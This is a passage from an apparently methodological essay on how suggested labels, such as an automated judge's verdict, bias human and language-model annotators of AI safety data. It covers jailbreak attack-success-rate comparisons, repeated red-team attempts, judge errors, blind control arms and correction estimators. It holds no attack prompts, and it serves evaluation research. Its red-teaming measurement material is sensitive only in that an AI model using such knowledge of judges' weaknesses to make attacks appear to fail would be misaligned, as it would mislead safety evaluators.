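The annotator also needs to know how accurate the judge is on replies like this one. A judge may do well overall because most replies are easy. If it flags 60 per cent of harmful scam templates and 50 per cent of harmless ones, a flag should raise the annotator's probability that a template is harmful only from 0.4 to 0.44.

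Now suppose annotators label 1,000 replies, 400 of which are harmful. They judge each reply to have a 0.4 probability of being harmful, and they always choose the more likely label. Without the first judge's verdicts, they label every reply harmless. With the verdicts, they copy the judge every time, because a "harmful" verdict raises the probability above 0.5 and a "harmless" verdict lowers it to 0.14.

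| | Blind labels | Labels given after seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Replies labelled harmful | 0 | 440 |
| Correct labels | 600 | 800 |
| Judge's apparent accuracy | 56% | 100% |

The judge's true accuracy is 80 per cent. The cued labels are much more accurate than the blind ones, but they are useless for testing the judge because they are its own verdicts. The blind labels also lead to a wrong estimate of its accuracy, because these annotators knew too little. The team could improve the blind labels by using specialists, but adding annotators who follow the verdict would only produce more copies of it.

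With a judge this good, any annotator whose own probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8 should end up copying it. Sensible annotators can therefore remove nearly all the independent human judgement from the borderline cases, where a team most wants it.

A later reviewer who sees the judge's "harmful" verdict and a human "harmful" label may also count them as two pieces of evidence. If the reviewer gives both equal weight, the estimated probability that the item is harmful rises from 0.4 to 0.73 and then to 0.91. It should have stopped at 0.73, because the annotator only repeated the judge's verdict.

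### Uses that survive and uses that fail

The cued labels in this example are reasonable for training a classifier, since 800 of them are right instead of 600. The main risk is that their mistakes follow a pattern. A classifier can learn the judge's consistent error about scam templates more easily than it can learn unrelated human slips. If annotators copy nearly all of the judge's verdicts, the classifier will also do little more than imitate the judge.

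Cued labels can also work for triage, where a team decides which replies a specialist should read first. A false alarm wastes some of the specialist's time, but the specialist can correct it. The labels are less suitable if nobody reads the replies marked harmless, because the judge's misses will go unnoticed.

Suggested labels are even less of a problem when the goal is to find examples of dangerous behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that some red-teaming serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a system can fail but doesn't estimate how often. Once someone has found a reply with working instructions for a weapon, other people can check the reply itself, so it no longer matters that a suggested label drew attention to it.

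Cued labels fail most clearly when they are used to test the judge that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's score rose sharply when they compared its output with labels it had suggested, and reviewing disagreements can't recover errors that annotators have already accepted. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that if people's preferences form through interaction with an AI system, satisfying them can't show whether the system respected people or changed what they wanted. High agreement with cued labels is similarly ambiguous, because the judge may have been accurate or merely persuasive.

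Cued labels can also give a worse estimate of prevalence, the share of replies that are harmful, even when each label is more likely to be right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful. Blind annotators miss 60 of them and wrongly mark 60 harmless ones, so they mark 100 in total and estimate the correct rate of 10 per cent. With a judge's help, they miss only 10 and wrongly mark 50. This halves the number of wrong labels, from 120 to 60, but they now mark 140 replies and estimate a rate of 14 per cent.

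Mistakes by blind annotators usually won't cancel out so neatly, and a cue could just as well improve the estimate. But accuracy on individual replies doesn't guarantee an accurate count. To report how often a model misbehaves, a team has to know how many mistakes its annotators make in each direction.

### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers often use attack success rates, which are prevalence estimates, to claim that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues say that in such a comparison the rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must validly measure its quantity. In their account, the judge of success can be a person or a program, so both conditions also apply to human annotators.

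For a single attempt per prompt, they write the expected result as

expected rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each, but the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. These figures imply that the judge catches 76 per cent of successes against the first system and wrongly counts 16 per cent of failures as successes. For the second system, the corresponding rates are 90 and 30 per cent. The second system looks more dangerous only because the judge's error rates differ between the two.

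A cue could cause the same problem if it affects the two systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study whose automated judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. Annotators who saw and followed those verdicts would rate Claude 2.1 as more harmful than it was. A comparison can therefore be unfair even if annotators see the same kind of suggestion for every model.

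If the hit rate and false-alarm rate under the cue are the same for both systems, their ranking will usually stay the same. With a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, true success rates of 30 and 20 per cent become expected measured rates of 38 and 32 per cent. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, but the more vulnerable system still has the higher measured rate.

Repeated attempts make false alarms much more serious. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first method could choose from 392 replies per prompt, while the second had only one. A prompt with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98 per cent of the time.

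The same arithmetic applies to labelling mistakes. Suppose a system never gives a harmful reply, an attacker tries each prompt 50 times, and annotators label every reply. If they wrongly mark 1 per cent of replies as harmful, and their mistakes are independent, about 40 per cent of prompts will appear to have succeeded at least once. A cue that raises the false-alarm rate to 2 per cent will raise that figure to 64 per cent.

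Annotators may also raise false alarms when told that a prompt is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that some asked for tips on adult dating apps or asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. They thought only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. An annotator who trusts the "harmful" description might count an ordinary answer as a successful attack.

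Labels can fail the test of conceptual coherence even when they are all correct. FAR.AI counted only replies that achieved the attacker's aim, while another project might count any unsafe reply. Both could publish an attack success rate, but the difference between their rates would be weak evidence of which model is safer.

### Whether annotators hold a stable view

The measurement model assumes that there is something for the label to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is often doubtful when researchers treat labels as human preferences. Some responses are non-attitudes, which people give to complete the task when they have no real opinion. Others are constructed preferences, which people form as they answer, from whatever considerations come to mind. A cue should influence both more than it would a settled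 opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated similar items differently in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, and in the harm ratings from *PluriHarms*. They used a computer measure of similarity to pair the items, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in *PluriHarms*.

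The clearest cases come from PRISM, where some people scored identical replies more than once. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They called 25 non-attitudes and 14 constructed preferences, and attributed four others to confusion or carelessness. The last seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion. These categories depend on the researchers' view of what someone could plausibly have a preference about. A slip of the mouse might also lead an annotator to score the same reply 10 and then 100, and it can't be ruled out from the scores alone.

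The evidence from *PluriHarms* is weaker. All 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought the two prompts in four of those pairs deserved different scores. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons are cases in which the annotator correctly gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of comparisons.

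Even the equivalent pairs may not deserve identical scores. In one pair about a nuclear reactor, the first prompt asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator scored them 100 and 0. A gap that large is hard to defend, but a smaller one might be reasonable, since the first prompt sounds more like sabotage and the second more like reckless operation.

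The way Li and colleagues made the dataset adds to the doubt. They had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and kept at most two from each set. If the two reactor prompts came from the same original, one was meant to be more harmful than the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens when a team removes inconsistent annotators. To measure consistency, they divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme, such as child harm, by the variation in random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent annotators, those below the median on this ratio, gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent annotators reportedly reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

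The appendix gives a smaller number. In simulated five-person votes, the majority changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11 per cent) when the team kept only the more consistent annotators, and on another 11 prompts when it kept only the less consistent ones. Adding the two gives almost exactly the published percentage, though that percentage may instead refer to a smaller set of prompts.

Annotators can also look consistent on this ratio because they fail to distinguish between prompts. Suppose five prompts about child harm range from a worried parent's question to a request for help with abuse. An annotator who scores all five at 100 shows no variation within the theme and looks perfectly consistent, while one who distinguishes between them with scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 looks less consistent. Dividing by each person's overall variation doesn't solve this if the first annotator also gave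 low scores to a few prompts on other subjects.

Annotators who rate nearly everything close to the maximum would therefore look consistent and have high average scores. This could explain at least part of the 13-point difference, especially because the dataset deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts. Excluding "inconsistent" annotators might then remove some of the most discerning ones and make the labels harsher without making them more valid.

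Consistency would be poor protection against cues. If the screen shows "Harmful" every time an annotator sees a reply, the annotator may give that reply the same wrong label every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since someone can apply an unusual interpretation of the criteria with perfect consistency.

The argument about missing preferences also applies only partly to safety labels. Someone who scores a greeting may have no preference to report, but instructions for making an explosive either work or don't, whatever the annotator thinks. An annotator without the expertise to tell may accept a suggested label, which can still be right or wrong. For an offensive joke, people's reactions may be all there is to measure. If annotators form those reactions while reading the screen, it is much harder to say how they would have labeled the joke without the screen's influence.

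### If no label is free of cues

One could object that blind labels have no special status. Annotators always see a question, a set of answers and some instructions, all of which can affect their choice. A label is blind only to a particular cue, such as the judge's verdict, so "biased by a cue" might just mean "given under conditions the researcher dislikes".

The objection is right that no screen is neutral, but some screens suit a particular claim better than others. It is useful to ask whether the labelling conditions match the claim someone wants to make from the data.

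| Claim | What annotators should see |
|---|---|
| The automated judge agrees with independent human judgement | The rule for harmfulness, but not the judge's verdict |
| The attack achieved its aim | The attacker's aim, but not the attacker's rating |
| Strangers would find this post offensive | The post as strangers would see it |
| Moderators make good decisions with this tool | The tool's suggestions, as they would appear at work |

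Testing the last claim requires cued labels, because the moderators will see the tool's suggestions when they work. To find out whether their decisions are good, the team would still have to compare those decisions with separate judgements made without the tool.

People can still disagree about the claim after a team has matched the conditions to it, as they do when a platform has to choose between strangers' reactions to a dialect and its speakers' understanding of it. But the team can no longer defend a cue by saying that every label has one. The judge's verdict differs from instructions that define harmfulness because the instructions are part of what the team wants to measure and the verdict is part of what it wants to test.

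Matching also shows when someone has drawn conclusions that old labels don't support. The examples of 0 and 100 in *PluriHarms* do little to weaken a claim that its annotators found one prompt worse than another. They matter much more if a developer reports that the public would rate a prompt's harmfulness at 64 out of 100.

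## Detecting, preventing and correcting the effect

A team that wants to measure how far a cue has shifted its labels needs labels for the same items from similar people who did not see the cue. With even a few hundred of these blind labels, the team can also correct its estimate of the overall rate of harm, but not the individual labels.

### A randomised blind arm

A team can test whether a suggested label changes its data by randomly assigning annotators to two groups, one that sees the suggestion and one that doesn't, and keeping everything else on the screen the same. Both groups should work over the same days and hours, and label either the same items or random draws from one pool. The difference between the groups in the share of items labelled harmful then estimates the suggestion's effect.

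This comparison can take a lot of labels. Say blind annotators label 30 per cent of replies harmful, and the team wants to detect a rise to 35 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

labels, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 labels per arm. A rise to 40 per cent would take only about 350.

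The formula assumes that the labels are independent, but labels from one annotator tend to resemble each other because some people are harsher than others. If each annotator labels m items and the correlation between one annotator's labels is ρ, the team has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 items each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each arm needs about 2,680 labels from 134 annotators. With 200 items each, it needs about 15,000 labels from 75 annotators. A team that pays by the label should therefore recruit more people and give each of them fewer items.

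Alternatively, each annotator can label some items with the suggestion and some without. This takes fewer labels because each person's harshness mostly cancels out, but what annotators learn from the suggestions may affect their later unaided labels. Putting the unaided items first avoids that problem, but then practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference between the two sets of labels.

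A model's suggestions can change many labels without changing the overall rate of harmful labels. Suppose the model marks a third of the replies "Harmful". Blind annotators mark 60 per cent of those replies harmful, and 15 per cent of the rest. Annotators who see the suggestions mark 78 per cent and 6 per cent. The overall rate is 30 per cent in both arms. To detect the effect, the team has to save the suggestions for the blind arm's items too, so that it can compare how often each arm agrees with them.

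### Planted errors, repeats and reworded pairs

A team can add special items to both arms to learn more about how annotators respond to the cue.

| Addition | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong suggestions | How often annotators accept an answer known to be wrong | Needs items with a clear right answer, which may be the easiest to correct |
| Repeated items | How often annotators change their labels even when the screen stays the same | Annotators may remember their first answer |
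| Reworded pairs | Whether a cue changes the label of an item that annotators don't recognise | The new wording may change how harmful the item is |

Planted errors measure undercorrection directly. If annotators accept about 40 per cent of them, roughly 90 independent judgements will give a margin of error of 10 points. The blind arm should label the same items to show how often annotators make those mistakes unaided. The team must keep planted errors fairly rare, or annotators will become more suspicious than in ordinary work. It must also remove the resulting labels before releasing the dataset.

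Having annotators label the same items twice shows how much of a change is just noise. If they change 12 per cent of their labels when they see the items without a suggestion both times, and 20 per cent when a suggestion appears the second time, the suggestion probably accounts for only about eight of those 20 percentage points.

For a reworded pair, the team could write a second version of the bank message with a different bank and different phrasing. Each annotator would see one version with the suggestion and the other without. If the team chooses at random which version gets the suggestion, a small difference in harmfulness between the versions will average out.

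### Datasets without a blind arm

Researchers who reuse a published dataset usually can't rerun the labelling, but they can check the labels for signs that a cue influenced them. Draws and colleagues tested for this among crowdworkers who judged whether search results supported or opposed a position, such as keeping zoos open. Across 109 workers, a worker's first label had a correlation of 0.31 with the average of their later labels. The test requires only the labels, the annotators' identifiers and the order in which they worked.

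This correlation could come from anchoring on the first label or from workers' own opinions. Those opinions correlated with workers' average label at 0.27, so someone who liked zoos may have read support into the first result and all the others. If each annotator saw the items in a separate random order, a researcher could instead test whether later labels depend on how *other* people rated that annotator's first item. The annotator's opinions can't have affected which item came first, so this would be better evidence that the item influenced the later labels.

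If a model suggested the labels and the dataset includes the model's scores, a researcher can compare how annotators labelled replies just below and just above the cut-off. Suppose the screen showed "Harmful" for scores of 0.50 and above. Replies that scored 0.49 and 0.51 should be almost equally harmful, so if annotators marked 38 per cent of the first group and 57 per cent of the second as harmful, the suggestion is the most likely reason for the difference. But this comparison measures the effect only near the cut-off, where annotators may be unusually easy to sway.

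A researcher can also score the model that made the suggestions against the corrected labels and compare it with a similar model that made none. Berzak and colleagues did this with two parsing programs, and each had an advantage of more than three points when scored against its own corrected output. In a safety dataset, a large advantage would be a reason to suspect anchoring, but the model might just be better at the task.

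If the original texts are available, the best option is to have new annotators label a random sample blind. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the new annotators may differ from the original ones and standards may have changed.

### Blind labels before the cue

The simplest way to prevent the effect is to hide the cue from annotators. If a team wants a model's suggestions to help annotators notice what they missed, it can collect a label before showing the suggestion, then let the annotator revise it. The team should save both labels and use the first to test the model, because the suggestion may have influenced the second.

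In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used this procedure with teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's score and reasons for each quality, rated how much they agreed, and could change their own score. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that the judge could be wrong, but did not mention having deliberately altered some of its scores by at least two points.

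The analysis covers 26 of these planted errors and 80 AI scores that were close to correct.

| Result | Planted errors | AI scores close to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| Experts who disagreed (agreement of 1 or 2) | 44% | 10% |
| Experts who revised their own score | 21% | 17% |

Experts agreed less with a randomly chosen planted error than with a randomly chosen correct score about 77 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 would be chance). They noticed 55 per cent of four-point errors but only 29 per cent of two-point errors. They also caught excessive praise (51 per cent) more often than excessive criticism (40 per cent).

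These detection rates are probably higher than a safety team would get with a model's natural mistakes, because Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that required outside knowledge to spot and errors on which the experts had no clear consensus. A model's mistakes on red-team transcripts are often of these two kinds.

Failing to notice a planted error did not usually distort an expert's own score. Of the revisions experts made after seeing such an error, 17 per cent moved towards it, or about 11 of 312 ratings. Having already committed to a score may have protected them by making them reluctant to change it. But that reluctance could also stop people from accepting good corrections, and annotators who see the suggestion first would have no earlier score to defend.

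The AI sometimes helped. It pointed out that a biology video, which all 12 experts had accepted, put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. On the scores that Dong and colleagues had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment.

Part of that improvement may come from the reference scores, because the researcher who settled them had also read the AI's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against various summaries of the experts' own blind scores. Dong and colleagues also had no group that rated the videos a second time without the AI, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Agreement between experts rose from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 to 0.50, but a shared cue can raise agreement even if accuracy doesn't improve.

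A labelling team could control for the effect of practice by having a random third of its annotators judge the items a second time without a suggestion. The whole procedure requires an extra judgement on every item, so a large project might use it only on a random sample.

### Warnings and "consider the opposite"

Warning annotators about anchoring is much cheaper than collecting two labels, but the evidence that it works is poor. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, adapted Choi and colleagues' experiment to test such a warning. Education analysts assigned topics to passages from Missouri school improvement plans without suggestions, with a language model's suggestions, or with suggestions and a prominent warning. The warning explained anchoring bias, said researchers had found it in this kind of work, and asked the analysts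 to be "extra critical".

| Condition | Agreement with the model | Kappa between analysts | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 54.6% | 0.57 | 74 |
| Suggestions | 73.4% | 0.71 | 71 |
| Suggestions and warning | 71.4% | 0.69 | 90 |

The warning removed only about two of the 19 points that the suggestions had added. Analysts also worked faster after reading the request to be extra critical than in either of the other conditions, though practice may explain this because they did the warned documents last.

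The study's design could have hidden a real benefit of the warning. Two of the six analysts had already read it in an earlier stage, and all six had spent an hour discussing topics together, so they may already have known about the bias when they did their "unwarned" work. The averages are also unstable with so few analysts. Kappa is based on two pairs, and with the warning it rose from 0.72 to 0.79 in one pair but fell from 0.69 to 0.59 in the other.

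Akter and colleagues also compared how often analysts assigned each of 13 topics and found no significant differences between conditions. They take this as a sign that the analysts did not rely on the model too heavily. But the test could easily have missed an effect. For one common topic, the estimated effect of suggestions had a standard error of 6.7 points, so even a 12-point shift would not have been significant. Analysts could also have moved topics to different passages to match the model without changing the totals.

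Discussion between people who have and haven't seen a model's suggestions may be an alternative to warnings. In the earlier stage, two analysts listed topics without seeing the model's list, two saw the list, and two saw it with a warning. The warned pair's list overlapped most with the model's. When all six met, they agreed on 13 topics, including five the model had missed, such as attendance. They also rejected two of the model's topics as too broad. However, the pair who hadn't seen the model's list had already found 15 topics and might have supplied most of the additions.

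"Consider the opposite" gives annotators a more specific task than a warning does. Before accepting a suggested label of "Harmful", they have to write down a reason the reply might be harmless. This should weaken the suggestion's influence if anchors work by selective retrieval.

Akter and colleagues did not test this technique, though they suggest structured protocols for future work. The closest evidence from checking a model's answers comes from Jain and colleagues, who report that arguments for and against an answer reduced undercorrection but increased overcorrection. To find out whether arguing against every suggestion has the same effect, a team could add a third arm to the randomised test and include both planted errors and correct suggestions in all three arms.

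### A checklist for task design

Before collecting labels, a team can look for cues it has overlooked. Draws and colleagues adapted a checklist for business decisions into 12 questions about a labelling task, each covering a different bias. They include whether annotators could focus too much on a reference point, whether the design reveals what other people thought of an item, whether some information stands out for no good reason, and whether annotators could gain by judging some items differently. No question is specifically about a model's suggestion, because the checklist dates from 2021, but the one about reference points would cover it.

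A "yes" means only that a bias is possible. The team can then measure it, change the task, or record it as a limitation. Three of the researchers who developed the checklist applied it to 27 crowdsourcing papers published between 2018 and 2020, and concluded that anchoring could have affected 22 of them. Only eight of the papers discussed any of the biases the researchers identified.

In their search-results experiment, Draws and colleagues used the checklist to decide which biases to test for in a pilot. After finding signs of anchoring, they removed ambiguous search results and recruited workers with better records. The correlation between first and later labels fell from 0.31 to 0.04, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.21 to 0.79.

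Several things changed at once, and the second round had only 56 workers, so it isn't clear what removed the correlation. Dropping ambiguous items is also a poor solution for safety data, because a benchmark without borderline replies would have much cleaner labels but provide little information about the cases where a model's safeguards are most likely to fail.

### Correcting a rate

Suppose a team has already collected 10,000 cued labels, and they mark 24 per cent of replies harmful. It can't afford to relabel everything, so it draws 500 of the replies at random and collects blind labels for them. In this sample, the blind labels mark 31 per cent harmful and the existing cued labels mark 25 per cent. The difference estimator combines these figures:

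corrected rate = mean of all cued labels + mean of (blind label − cued label) in the sample.

With "harmful" counted as 1 and "not harmful" as 0, the corrected rate is 24 + (31 − 25) = 30 per cent. It is one percentage point lower than the blind rate because the sample happened to contain a slightly higher proportion of replies with a cued label of "harmful" than the full dataset.

The margin of error depends mainly on how often the blind and cued labels differ. In this example, they differ on 14 per cent of the sample, or 70 replies:

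| | Cued label harmful | Cued label not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind label harmful** | 105 | 50 |
| **Blind label not harmful** | 20 | 325 |

The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √[(0.14 − 0.06²) / 500], or about 3 points, so the corrected rate is probably between 27 and 33 per cent. If the team had used only the 500 blind labels, the margin would have been about 4 points. The cued labels improve the estimate about as much as another 280 blind labels would.

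The cued labels are useful here only because they usually match the blind ones. If the two sets had differed on 25 per cent of replies, with the same six-point gap, the margin of error would have been wider than for the blind labels alone. The team would then have done better to report only the blind rate.

The estimator also needs a random sample. Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing validation cases from every category and level of uncertainty, which is a good way to find a judge's weaknesses. But a team that adds extra borderline cases has to give each of them less weight, or the correction will mostly reflect those cases.

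The two sets of labels must differ only in the cue. If each cued label came from a vote of three annotators, each blind label should too, and the annotators should have similar training and the same instructions. If a few people supply all 500 blind labels, the true margin will be wider than the formula gives, for the same reason that a randomised test needs more labels when each annotator does many items.

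Most importantly, the blind labels have to be accurate, because the estimator gives the rate that blind annotators would have reported for all 10,000 replies, including their mistakes. If they can't tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work, the corrected rate could be less accurate than the original. For replies like these, specialists should label the sample blind.

Correcting the overall rate doesn't correct the individual labels. Judging from the sample, about 1,000 of the 10,000 replies have a cued label of "not harmful" but would get "harmful" from blind annotators, and about 400 would change the other way, but the team doesn't know which ones. It could raise the rate to 30 per cent by changing 600 randomly chosen "not harmful" labels to "harmful", but only about 80 of those changes would match a blind label, and the other 520 would introduce new errors.

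For the same reason, a team can't apply one correction to every part of a dataset, and to compare models, it needs a random blind sample from each.

Another approach is to estimate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, then work backwards to the true rate. If the blind labels are right, the cued labels in the example flag 105 of the 155 harmful replies (68 per cent) and 20 of the 345 harmless ones (6 per cent). Solving for the true rate gives about 29 per cent, close to the difference estimator's 30. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these two error rates in a statistical model for automated judges and allows them to vary between kinds of output. Reusing error rates from an earlier dataset is risky, because a judge or an annotator may do worse on harder replies.

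### Whether automated judges avoid the problem

An automated judge's prompt can anchor its labels, and in many systems that prompt includes an earlier score. This can happen even though the judge doesn't get tired and a team can clear everything it has seen before each new item.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing a prior score affects the grades that language models give. Eight models graded the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading rules. In another, it also included a statement that the text was a revision, the attempt number and a "prior score". The prior scores were random numbers below 4, so they carried no information about the quality of the text.

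Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with this extra information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. The eighth model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no clear change. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, and the effect was weakest when the models reviewed code.

The prompts differed in more than the number, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the prior score itself. The probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to different scores suggest that most of the change came from adding the information at all, and that the exact number mattered little. This looks more like a judge treating the text as one that had already failed than like the wheel of fortune, where people's estimates followed the number. Treating the text that way would be sensible if the prior scores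 had been real.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used human-labelled industry data and showed the judge a wrong earlier label. This prevented 48 per cent of the corrections the judge would otherwise have made, and changed 10 per cent of its correct answers to the wrong label. In a safety pipeline, a second judge that sees the first judge's verdict could likewise repeat the first judge's mistakes while appearing to confirm them.

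Asking the model to reason step by step did not reduce the effect on scores. Telling it to disregard the extra information did not either, though this did improve accuracy somewhat on the industry data. Newer models may behave differently, so a team should test the judge it uses.

Language models also anchor on ordinary questions with numerical answers. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models 100 questions, such as how many fjords Norway has. They counted a question as anchored if the anchors changed the answers by a statistically significant and fairly large amount. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22 per cent for a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering to about 61 per cent for a very small model. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) found that high anchors mostly raised the expected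 answer in six small, older models.

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies for anchoring on two small models. Telling the models to think carefully slightly raised the share of anchored questions, from 35 to 37 per cent in one and from 40 to 43 per cent in the other. Making the model set its own standard before answering reduced the share to 25 per cent in the first but had no effect on the second. As with people, a general request to be careful seems to do little to prevent anchoring.

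Chen and colleagues found that earlier items can also influence a judge when several passages are put in one prompt. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) found that each rating in a batch could depend on the ratings before it, and that the first position had a separate effect. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that checking several criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made a small judge more likely to mark a criterion as met. The effects on a larger judge were smaller.

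Even the grading rules can act as a cue. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that scores shifted with the order of the rules, the symbols used for the scores and the reference answer in the prompt. Some teams use this sensitivity on purpose. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tested whether a scored example would keep a judge's scale steady. The example could make scores more consistent but also make them all too high or too low.

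Cues are much easier to test on an automated judge than on people, because a team can give the judge the same reply hundreds of times, with and without a prior score, and earlier attempts won't affect later ones. The team can then leave out any information that changes the verdict without improving it. Some cases will be difficult. For example, Dubois and colleagues suggest giving judges useful context such as the original evaluation score, but that score could also anchor them.

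The disadvantage is that one judge may label an entire dataset. When a cue affects only some annotators, the others can outvote them, but a bias in a single judge will affect every label it gives.

### What a dataset should disclose

Anyone who reuses a label needs to know what the annotator saw before giving it. The written instructions aren't enough, because they may omit a preselected button or the model's score beside a reply. Draws and colleagues suggest adding a completed copy of their checklist to a dataset's datasheet, the document that describes how the dataset was made. For safety labels, the datasheet should also include screenshots of every version of the form, and the data files should record the details that differ from one label to another.

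| What to disclose | What it allows others to do |
|---|---|
| The suggestion shown with each item, the model that made it, and whether the form preselected it | Avoid testing that model, or close relatives of it, on labels it suggested |
| The first label and any revised label, with what the annotator saw in between | Use the blind label to test a judge and the revised one to train a classifier |
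| The attacker's aim and self-rating, and who could see them | Tell whether a reviewer's rating was independent of the attacker's |
| The order and time of each label, with an anonymous identifier for the annotator | Look for effects of earlier items, fatigue and individual harshness |
| The worked examples, content warnings, pay and rules for rejecting work | Judge what annotators thought the requester wanted |
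| How the team chose items for a second review, and what the reviewers saw | Estimate which errors the review could not have caught |
| The results of any blind arm or planted errors | Correct a rate, or decide that the labels don't need correcting |

Some of this information could identify annotators, especially exact times combined with personal details, so a team may need to round the times or restrict access. The team can still publish a good deal. For example, Dong and colleagues released the blind and assisted ratings without names, along with a full list of the planted errors.

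Teams should save the model's suggestions during labelling. The developer may later withdraw or update the model, and running a newer version on the same replies won't show what the annotators saw.
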